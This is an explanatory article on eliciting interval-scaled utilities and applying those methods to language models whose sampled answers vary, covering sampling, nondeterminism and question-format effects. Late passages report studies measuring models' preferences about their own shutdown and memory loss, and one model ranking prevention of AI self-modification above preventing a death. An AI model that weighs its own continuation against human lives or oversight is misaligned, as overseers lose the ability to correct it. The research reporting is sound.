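# Measuring AI Systems' Preferences over Risky Options When Their Answers Vary

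## Interval-scaled utility and how a language model gives an answer

In decision theory, utility is a number that represents an outcome's place in an agent's preferences. Some ways of measuring it only rank outcomes, while others use gambles to find how large the gaps in the ranking are. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using gambles this way in 1926, and in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which it works. They had people in mind, but researchers now put similar gambles to large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece and are already used in negotiation, lending and household saving (Buchanan and Foster, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 2026). A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which the classical theory does not account for.

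### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, records only order, so a geologist could relabel grades 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 50. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also lets one compare differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps stay equal after conversion to Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86), but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ratios make sense only on a ratio scale, such as length or absolute temperature, which has a true zero and an arbitrary unit.

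If an agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C, its utilities for A, B and C could be 1, 0.99 and 0, or they could be 1, 0.01 and 0. B is nearly as good as A under the first assignment and nearly as bad as C under the second. Asking the agent which of two outcomes it prefers can't show which assignment is right, because both fit the same ranking.

The difference matters for risky options because the standard way to value one is to average over its outcomes, and averages need at least an interval scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one option gives an even chance of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes, which is all an ordinal scale records,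 but it raises the second option's average to 5, so the second option now looks better.

### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities, such as A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries that one can build from a given set of outcomes, and in its standard form it rests on four axioms:

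- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, it still does so after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

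Any ranking would need the first two. Continuity guarantees that there is a point of indifference to find. Continuity looks doubtful when C is terrible. Many people would refuse any gamble between $10 and death, however small the chance of death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

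Independence has caused more trouble. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In a version with modern figures, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first answer requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to the three amounts can produce both answers.

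By the theorem, if an agent satisfies the axioms, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. The agent does not need to calculate u or know that it exists.

The utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. If the expected value of u represents the agent's preferences, so does the expected value of u' = a·u + b for any b and any a above 0, but not that of any other function. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is therefore an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

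The three outcomes can now have numbers. Fix the ends of the scale at u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and suppose the agent turns out to be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

B lies four fifths of the way from C to A. If the agent had been indifferent at a 10% chance of A, u(B) would have been 0.1, and B would have been little better than C. Setting u' = 50·u + 10 gives a scale from 10 to 60, with C at 10, B at 50 and A at 60. The gap between A and B is a quarter of the gap between B and C on either scale. But the ratio of u(A) to u(B) changes from 1.25 to 1.2, so it has no meaning.

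The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, which also limits comparison between agents. If a second agent is indifferent at 60% where the first was at 80%, then B stands lower between C and A for the second agent than for the first. This does not show that the second agent cares less about B, because nothing in the choices ties one agent's unit to the other's, whether the agents are people or language models. The encyclopedia gives the example of two people choosing a holiday, where one may find Cardiff a dream come true and the other may find it merely the least bad option.

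### Risk aversion as a curve

When the outcomes are sums of money, u is a function of the amount, and the shape of its curve describes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the number of dollars, and it can take a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The expected value of the toss, the probability-weighted average of its payoffs, is $50. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is the utility of $25. The agent is therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain $25, so $25 is the toss's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, which here is also $25.

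The premium arises because the curve flattens. The first $25 raises utility by 5, and the next $75 raises it by another 5. If the curve were a straight line, the certainty equivalent would be $50 and the premium would be zero, making the agent risk neutral. If the curve grew steeper, the agent would want more than $50 to give up the toss.

Studies often assume that an agent's utility curve belongs to a particular family and then estimate its curvature. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) assume that language models have the utility function u(x) = x^ρ, where ρ = 1 means risk neutrality and a lower ρ means risk aversion. The square root function has ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.8, the same coin toss would be worth about $42.

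An agent that obeys the axioms may give up expected money for safety because it values each extra dollar less than the one before, or because it dislikes risk itself. Its choices will look the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the curvature of its utility function which reason applies. The gaps on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale therefore measure which risks an agent will accept for which prizes, and treating them as amounts of satisfaction requires a further argument.

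### How a model arrives at "A" or "B"

The simplest way to question a language model about risk is to offer it two labelled options and ask for the label of the one it chooses. In an example from Buchanan and Foster, the options are two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of 10%. For Option B, the figures are 12% and 20%. The respondent must reply with only "A" or "B". These letters label the options, not the three outcomes of the earlier example.

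A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) what happens at each step. The model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

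P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the model's user or operator sets. The formula has exactly the same form as a standard model in economics of choice with a random component.

If tokens other than "A" and "B" have negligible probability, only the gap between two logits matters. Write d for the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Then

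P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

Suppose the logits are 2 for "A" and 1 for "B", so that d = 1. At temperature 1 the probability of "A" is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the gap, and the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the token with the highest logit. The model then answers "A" every time, and would do so even if the gap were 0.01.

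At any temperature above zero, the software picks the token by a random draw. Suppose the first 0.73 of a line of length 1 is assigned to "A" and the rest to "B". A pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output behaves like chance, picks a point on the line, and the model answers with the letter assigned to that point. Computing the logits involves no random draw, so under controlled conditions the same prompt produces the same logits, and the answers differ because the draws differ.

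Many current models are reasoning models, which write a chain of intermediate text before they answer. The user may or may not see this chain. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the chain is a sequence of sampled tokens. The software appends each token to the text so far, and the model computes new logits from the longer text, so a different word early on can change the rest of the chain. Tak and colleagues illustrate how the chain can affect the answer with a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. A model that works out the expected values in its chain finds that the gamble is worth $10 on average and takes it. When instructed to show fear, the model can calculate the same value but write that it should avoid gambles, and then decline.

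For a reasoning model, the probability of answering "A" is an average over all the chains it might write. Suppose that 60% of chains focus on expected value and lead to "A" with probability 0.99, while the other 40% focus on safety and lead to "A" with probability 0.1. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1, or about 63%, which no single set of logits contains. The effect of temperature is also harder to predict, because it applies to every token of the chain and can change how often each line of reasoning occurs.

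### A fixed preference and a variable answer

Here, a language model's "preference" means a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about inner experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write on decision theory instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains an agent's choices. Many economists use the choice-based sense, which is convenient because an agent that must choose something automatically has complete preferences. But one answer from a respondent that draws its answers at random is not a pattern, so Buchanan and Foster treat it as an open question whether a model's default choices are stable enough to count as a preference.

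A model's single answers can violate the axioms even when the scores behind them are consistent. For example, a model might choose among three prizes two at a time, with a logit gap of 1 in favour of the first over the second, 1 in favour of the second over the third, and 2 in favour of the first over the third. At temperature 1, it picks the higher-scored prize with probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%. If it answers each question once, with independent draws, its three answers will form a cycle about 13% of the time, with each prize beating one of the others and losing to the other. Read strictly, those answers violate transitivity, and no utility function fits them.

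The search for an indifference point runs into the same difficulty. When the theorem's agent with u(B) = 0.8 chooses between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, it takes B whenever p is below 0.8 and the lottery whenever p is above 0.8. A model given the same choice might have a logit gap of 10 × (p − 0.8) in favour of the lottery. At p = 0.9, it would take the lottery 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At p = 0.7, it would take the lottery 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% of the time at temperature 0.5. The split would be even at both temperatures only at p = 0.8.

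The theorem assumes an agent with a fixed preference between any two lotteries, but the model gives only a probability of each answer. The theorem therefore doesn't justify calling that even split the model's indifference point and reading 0.8 off it as before. It also doesn't justify treating the 73%, which a change of temperature alone would raise to 88%, as a measure of how much better the lottery is.

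## Procedures that find a point of indifference

For a respondent who gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, a point of indifference is the amount or probability at which the answer changes as an analyst raises it. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, describes the simplest way to look for one. The respondent compares a sure outcome w with a lottery that pays x with probability p and y otherwise. The analyst fixes three of these four quantities and varies the fourth. Varying p gives the standard gamble, and varying w gives the certainty equivalent. In the multiple price list and the tradeoff method, the respondent compares two lotteries, and most or all of the questions include no sure outcome.

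### The standard gamble

In the example of outcomes A, B and C, u(B) = 0.8 came from a standard gamble. A lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst was exactly as good as getting B for certain, so B's utility was 0.8. The analyst repeats the comparison for every other outcome between the best and the worst. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the version common in health research, in which the sure option is a period in some state of illness and the lottery offers perfect health or immediate death.

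The analyst can ask for the indifference point directly or estimate it from a series of choices. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026) used a series of choices. The researchers described five life situations to about 300 people in the UK, specifying the career, relationships and level of fitness in each, and added death as a sixth outcome. Participants chose between one situation for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. The chance of the worse one began at 1 in 2 and fell to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble. If someone refused at 1 in 5 and accepted at 1 in 10, the researchers took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 14%. If the worse situation has a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1,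 the certain situation has a utility of 0.86.

Cooper and colleagues mostly used three neighbouring situations at a time, so the analyst has to join the local scales. Suppose there are four outcomes, E, D, C and B, ordered from least to most preferred, with u(E) = 0 and u(B) = 1. The respondent is indifferent between D and a 70% chance of C (otherwise E), and between C and a 60% chance of B (otherwise D). Then u(D) = 0.7·u(C) and u(C) = 0.6 + 0.4·u(D), which gives u(C) = 0.83 and u(D) = 0.58. Farquhar notes that imprecise answers to such local gambles cause little error in the utilities as long as the indifference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

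The standard gamble measures utility on an interval scale if the respondent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and takes the stated probabilities at face value. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* that the method also works for outcomes that do not come in amounts, because only the probabilities have to vary finely.

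### The certainty equivalent

Here the lottery stays fixed and the sure amount varies. Suppose the lottery is a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, where a token is a counter in a game and not a piece of text. The respondent prefers the lottery to 8 tokens, prefers 10 tokens to the lottery, and switches at 9. With u(0) = 0 and u(20) = 1,

u(9) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The expected value of the lottery is 10 tokens, so the risk premium is 1.

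The analyst can now split each half of the scale in the same way. If a 50% chance of 9 tokens (otherwise nothing) is worth 4 for certain, then u(4) = 0.25. If a 50% chance of 20 (otherwise 9) is worth 14, then u(14) = 0.75. Four equal steps in utility therefore take 4, 5, 5 and 6 tokens, so the curve flattens slightly as the amounts rise. An analyst who assumes the power function u(x) = x^ρ needs only the first answer, 9 tokens. Solving (9/20)^ρ = 0.5 gives ρ ≈ 0.87. That function predicts answers of about 4.1 and 14.4 to the other two questions, so asking them tests the assumption.

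The procedure yields an interval scale under the same assumptions as the standard gamble, but it also needs finely graded outcomes. If the respondent always prefers more to less, there is only one switch to find. The data can also be used to check the axioms. For example, a 50% chance of 14 tokens, otherwise 4, has expected utility 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the respondent should again value it at 9 tokens.

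The lowest price at which people would sell a lottery often differs from the highest price at which they would buy it, so it matters which one an analyst asks for. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which selling prices implied a liking for risk and buying prices implied an aversion to it. Holt and Laury asked for choices instead of prices.

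### The multiple price list

Holt and Laury put ten choices on one sheet. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a 10% chance of their higher prize. The chance rises by ten percentage points per row, so B pays $3.85 for certain in the tenth row. A has the higher expected value in the first four rows and B in the other six, so a risk-neutral respondent chooses A four times and then switches. A more risk-averse respondent switches later.

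Suppose a respondent chooses A six times and then B. Somewhere between a 60% and a 70% chance of the higher prize, there is a probability p at which the two expected utilities are equal. Rearranging that equality gives

p × [u(3.85) − u(2.00)] = (1 − p) × [u(1.60) − u(0.10)].

The utility gap between $2.00 and $3.85 is therefore between 0.43 and 0.67 times the gap between $0.10 and $1.60. For a risk-neutral respondent, the ratio would be 1.23. The list compares only these two gaps, so many differently shaped utility curves would fit the result.

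To get a full utility function, Holt and Laury again assume the power family, written as u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1 − r), so that r = 0 means risk neutrality. Six safe choices then put r between 0.41 and 0.68. The interval scale depends on both the answers and the assumed family, and that assumption can change who counts as cautious. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* compares Holt and Laury's list with a method that assumes no parametric family, and reports that the two rank people quite differently by risk aversion.

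### How probability weighting biases the answers

All three procedures so far take stated probabilities at face value. People often don't. A person who weights probabilities treats them as larger or smaller than they are when valuing a lottery. If x is the better prize, with probability p, and y the worse, the value of the lottery becomes

w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y),

where w(p) is the weight on the better prize. Wakker and Deneffe report that, on average, people raise probabilities below one third and lower those above it. One formula that can produce this pattern, which Cooper and colleagues take from earlier work by Gonzalez and Wu, is

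w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 0.82 and γ = 0.71, the weighting function leaves a probability of one third almost unchanged and turns a probability of 0.5 into a weight of 0.45.

A respondent with these weights and linear utility, meaning that each token adds as much utility as the last, would give the same answers as before, to the nearest token. It would value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 0.45 × 20 = 9, a 50% chance of 9 at about 4, and a 50% chance of 20, otherwise 9, at 9 + 0.45 × 11, or about 14. An analyst who ignored the weighting would assign u(9) = 0.5 instead of the correct 0.45, on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(20) = 1, and would wrongly conclude that the respondent's utility is nonlinear.

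The standard gamble produces a similar error. This respondent's true utility for 15 tokens is 0.75, but indifference requires w(p) = 0.75, which happens only at p = 0.86, so the analyst records a utility of 0.86. For 4 tokens, the true utility is 0.20 and the analyst records 0.16. Because the method understates utility at the low end and overstates it at the high end, the respondent's linear utility function appears S-shaped.

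Consistency checks can expose the problem. The lottery between 14 and 4 tokens should be worth 9, but the respondent who weights probabilities values it at only 8.5. A 25% chance of 20 tokens should be worth 4, since both have a recorded utility of 0.25, but the respondent values it at about 5.5. In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville list this dependence on the probability used as a drawback of the conventional methods. They proposed comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of sure amounts, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

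Weighting can't explain every disagreement between the procedures. If a respondent finds 9 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of 20 equally good, an analyst should find the same match whether they vary the certain amount or the probability, however the respondent weights 50%. Hershey and Schoemaker tested this in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) by asking people for a certainty equivalent and later for the related probability, or the other way round. In *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker found that certainty equivalents generally make people look more risk-seeking than probability answers do. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people pay more attention to whatever they have to state, so naming a probability draws their attention to the risk.

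Researchers can measure the bias and correct for it. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, compared standard gamble values for three health states with values from the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up for better health. The two sets of values differed significantly, but the differences disappeared after the researchers corrected for probability weighting, loss aversion (counting losses more heavily than equal gains) and the curved utility of life years.

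### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe's method makes the correction unnecessary, because it never uses the value of the probability. The analyst chooses two reference amounts, say $9 and $16, and a starting amount of $25. The respondent then compares two lotteries:

- a 50% chance of $25, otherwise $16;
- a 50% chance of $Y, otherwise $9.

The second lottery is worse by $7 if the coin falls the wrong way, and the analyst raises Y until the better prize makes up for it. Suppose the respondent's utility is the square root of the amount and there is no probability weighting. The first lottery has expected utility 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. The second reaches 4.5 when Y is 36, since 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. The analyst, who doesn't know the utility function, can still write down what the indifference implies:

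0.5·u(36) + 0.5·u(9) = 0.5·u(25) + 0.5·u(16),

and so u(36) − u(25) = u(16) − u(9).

In the next question, $36 replaces $25 in the first lottery, and everything else stays the same. The respondent is now indifferent at Y = 49, which implies u(49) − u(36) = u(16) − u(9). The steps from $25 to $36 and from $36 to $49 therefore add the same utility, since both equal u(16) − u(9). Setting u(25) = 0 and u(49) = 1 gives u(36) = 0.5. The first step is $11 and the second is $13, so the utility curve is flattening.

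Now give the respondent the weight w(0.5) = 0.45. The first indifference becomes

0.45 × [u(Y) − u(25)] = 0.55 × [u(16) − u(9)].

Each utility step is now 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, times the reference gap, and the answers change to $38.72 and $55.42. The square roots of $25 and these two amounts are 5, 6.22 and 7.44, so the two steps are still equal. Because the distortion changes both steps equally, the analyst is right to place $38.72 halfway in utility between $25 and $55.42. A certainty equivalent would have misled the analyst. This respondent values a 50% chance of $55.42, otherwise $25, at $37.21. On a utility scale from 0 at $25 to 1 at $55.42, the analyst would assign $37.21 a utility of 0.5, although its true utility is 0.45.

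The method yields an interval scale if the weight on the growing prize stays the same from question to question. To ensure this under the main theories of probability weighting, the analyst keeps the probability fixed and puts both reference amounts below all the measured amounts, or both above them. The method also works when the probability is unknown. In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, the outcomes depended on which of two candidates won an election, and respondents received no figures for the candidates' chances.

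The experiments compared the tradeoff method with standard gambles and certainty equivalents. If people maximised expected utility, the amounts that the tradeoff method assigns utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 should get the same utilities in a standard gamble. The average standard gamble utilities were 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79 for money, and 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88 for years of life, though the latter came from only 20 people. Certainty equivalents also suggested more risk aversion than the tradeoff answers, but for money the difference was not significant. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the tradeoff method recovered the true curvature and that weighting and response effects distorted the others. The data are consistent with this, but nobody knows the participants' true utilities, so the case for the method rests mainly on the algebra. People may also have used a shortcut. In 16 of 81 cases, they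 added the same amount each time, which makes any utility curve look straight.

One drawback of the method is that each question depends on the previous answer. The $36 from the first question appears in the second, so an error there carries over into every later step. The analyst also can't decide in advance where the scale will end. In the life-years experiment, the analysis excluded four people because no lifespan on offer was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Wakker and Deneffe recommend checking the sequence by repeating it with different reference amounts, which should produce the same steps.

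### What changes with a language model

Language models cannot be paid their winnings, so their hypothetical choices cannot be compared with paid ones. In Holt and Laury's experiment with people, hypothetical questions missed most of the extra caution that large sums produced. At the original stakes, paid in cash, 40% of participants made six or more safe choices. When the stakes were 20 times higher, the figure was still 40% if the money was hypothetical, but it rose to 62% if the money was real. A certainty equivalent shows how a model answers questions about money, and other evidence would be needed to show that it handles real funds in the same way.

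In other respects a model is easier to question than a person. Farquhar warns that people anchor on their first answer and adjust too little afterwards. Wakker and Deneffe's participants could see their earlier answers on a separate sheet, and Cooper and colleagues put their least important gambles last in case people tired. An analyst can ask a model each question in a fresh context. The analyst can also split the ten rows of a price list into ten separate prompts, so that the model can't produce a tidy switch just by looking at the row above. Questions in the tradeoff method still depend on earlier answers, but the analyst can copy the $36 into a new prompt without revealing where the figure came from.

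Asking a model many questions also takes little effort. For the standard gamble, Wakker and Deneffe told people to consider every probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and write down where their preference changed. A model can answer all 101 questions one by one. With 20 outcomes, two of which serve as the ends of the scale, this takes 18 × 101 = 1,818 questions. The analyst can then check whether the preference switches only once instead of assuming it does. An analyst who can ask this many questions can also run tradeoff sequences with several pairs of reference amounts. These are worth running because the human average is no reason to think that a model also takes a probability of one third at face value.

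Researchers have already estimated certainty equivalents for current models, but this method requires an outcome that comes in amounts, such as money. A standard gamble can use any outcome that can be described in a sentence, including some that may be more interesting to ask a model about than money. For example, a coding assistant could choose between leaving a user's faulty program as it is and attempting a repair that might fix the program or delete it. If the assistant switches from leaving the program alone to attempting the repair when the chance of success reaches 95%, then leaving it alone has a utility of 0.95 on a scale where deletion is 0 and a successful repair is 1.

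### Why ratings are not a substitute

Having the respondent rate each outcome from 0 to 100 would be quicker, but Wakker and Deneffe object that nothing connects such ratings to choices under risk. Even if a respondent satisfies all the axioms, its ratings could be any increasing transformation of its utilities, so they establish only how it ranks the outcomes.

Defenders of ratings reply that a numbered scale encourages people to treat each point as equal, so that moving from 3 to 4 feels like moving from 8 to 9. Cooper and colleagues answer that steps can feel equal without being equal in utility. In their data, the median ratings of five life situations were evenly spaced at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. But when participants gambled with their own lives between neighbouring situations, the median participant treated a step down as 2.2 times as large as the step up, which puts the middle situation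 more than two thirds of the way from the worse to the better one. The figure is rough because the risks on offer jumped from 1 in 2 to 1 in 5, and some of the effect could be probability weighting. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with treating ratings as utilities.

Averaging ratings makes the problem worse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, study the common practice of having people score machine-written text from 1 to 5 and ranking systems by mean score. They prove that this can reverse a rater's true preference, even if the rater sees the five points as evenly spaced. Suppose a rater's utilities run from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds them up to the next whole number. One system always produces text worth 2.9, which scores 3. Another produces text worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, which scores 3 and 4. The second system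 has a higher mean score (3.5 versus 3) but a lower expected utility (2.6 versus 2.9). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, which would remove the rounding but not Wakker and Deneffe's objection, because a rating of 58 would still have no stated relation to a 58% chance of anything.

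## Where random answers come from and how they distort the result

If a language model answers the same question differently on different runs, a search for its indifference point may find several places where the answer changes, or a single one in the wrong place. Repeating the question more times corrects for some of this variation but not the rest, so an analyst needs to know the source of the variation.

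### Sources of variation

| Source | What differs between answers | Effect of averaging many repeats | Effect of temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw that picks the answer | Cancels it | Removes it |
| Sampled reasoning text | The chain that the model writes before it answers | Cancels it | Leaves a single chain, which may be untypical |
| Numerical differences in serving | The logits, by tiny amounts | Mostly cancels them | Leaves them, and they matter when two tokens nearly tie |
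| Instrument effects | The wording, option order, response format or surrounding task | Leaves them | Leaves them |

Hydari and Iqbal list further sources of randomness for AI agents, such as live databases and tools that fail, but these don't affect answers to a self-contained question about a lottery.

Sampling noise comes from token sampling and sampled reasoning text. Each repeat of an identical prompt is a fresh draw with the same choice probability, the probability that the model picks a given option. If that probability is 73%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points after 100 answers and 2.2 after 400. Two settings can distort the observed frequency. Some services let analysts fix the seed, the starting point of the pseudo-random number generator, and an analyst who uses the same seed for every repeat may collect 100 copies of one answer. Top-p sampling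 keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. If that total is 90%, an answer with a probability of 93% becomes certain, while one with a probability of 88% stays at 88%.

Numerical differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of a sum based on the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many requests the server is processing together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on what other users are sending.

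*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at temperature zero. The model produced the same text when a prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. In a batch of eight copies, the text first differed at the 58th token. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it shows that batch size can change the text but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar differences when the type or number of graphics processors changed, and calculating in 32-bit precision largely removed them.

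According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences barely affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the probabilities will be if a model is near indifference. A likely reason is that, in the formula for the choice between "A" and "B" at temperature 1, a small shift δ in the logit gap changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.02 would move a probability of 50% by half a percentage point, but a probability of 99% by only 0.02 of a point. Even half a point is small compared with the sampling error of 100 repeats.

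Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. Repeats collected over several weeks may then come from different models.

Instrument effects are harder to deal with. Take the lottery with a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, otherwise nothing, and suppose a model's true certainty equivalent is 9. Let the probability that it chooses a sure amount x be

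P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 9))).

Plotted against x, this is the model's choice curve, and it passes 50% at x = 9. Now suppose the model also favours whichever option comes first, by 0.5 on the logit scale. If the sure amount always comes first, the curve passes 50% at 8.5, and more repeats will bring the estimate closer to 8.5, not 9. Presenting the options in both orders equally often moves the crossing back to 9. But if the wording makes the sure option sound prudent, no opposite wording exactly cancels the effect, so the analyst can only try several wordings and see how much the result changes.

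### How large the sources are

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, compared the effects of temperature, paraphrasing and the surrounding task on models' answers. They asked five models questions such as which of two countries had cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Each question either stood alone or formed part of a task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature between 0 and 1. About 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance, which is also the rate for temperature.

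This probably means that temperature seldom changes which country the model favours. The softmax formula implies that temperature does change choice frequencies, but the researchers removed much of the randomness that temperature controls when they left out the roughly 20% of trials in which the answer changed with the order of the options.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to the models' choices among 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. The ranking was much the same in all five contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the gaps between utilities were less stable. They measured each utility relative to an outcome called "no change" and calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome was worth as much as another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts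 was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that spread must be estimation error, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rates were the same. The utilities also come from choice frequencies rather than gambles, so we cannot use this figure to determine how far a certainty equivalent would move.

Some changes were still substantial. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

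The effect of the surrounding task may not be an instrument effect, because a model writing a vlog script may be guessing what the user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences. In either case, an analyst who repeated the question in only one context would not discover that the answer differs in another.

A direct comparison between repeats and question formats comes from Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Hung put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats, five times each at temperature 1. The formats included a forced choice, a direct question about exchange rates, and two scales on which the model could collect points until a stated cost became too high. With some interview questions, this came to 11,528 responses. Hung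 standardised the scores and divided their variance as follows:

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between repeats of the same question | 31.1% |
| Outcomes that score differently in different formats, for all models alike | 29.7% |
| Format effects on particular outcomes that are specific to one model | 18.6% |
| Outcomes that score high or low everywhere | 17.9% |
| Differences between models that hold across formats | 2.7% |

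Researchers comparing models' preferences want to measure the quantity in the last row. Hung's headline figure of 87.6% compares the 18.6% with the 2.7%. It is the share of the variance between models that depends on the format, not a share of the total variance.

The same calculation shows how much repetition can achieve. With k formats and n repeats, the proportion of the variance in a model's profile of scores that a fresh set of formats and repeats would reproduce is

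0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/k + 0.328/(k·n)).

The numbers are variances before conversion to shares. For five formats and five repeats, the result is 0.35. Doubling the repeats raises it to 0.38, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. Even with infinitely many repeats, five formats would give only 0.42, because more repeats do not shrink the term 0.196/k.

These figures may not carry over to lotteries over money. Hung's outcomes concern the models' own situation, and the analysis covers only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes had too many missing scores. The formats may also measure different things. Scores from the two points-and-costs scales agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but forced-choice scores were unrelated to those from the scale that stated its costs in numbers (0.01). So at least one of those two formats isn't measuring what a researcher would call the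 model's preference. The format also affected how often the models answered. Hung got usable answers to 72% of the exchange-rate questions, compared with 92% on the scale that described its costs in words.

### One wrong answer can misdirect a search

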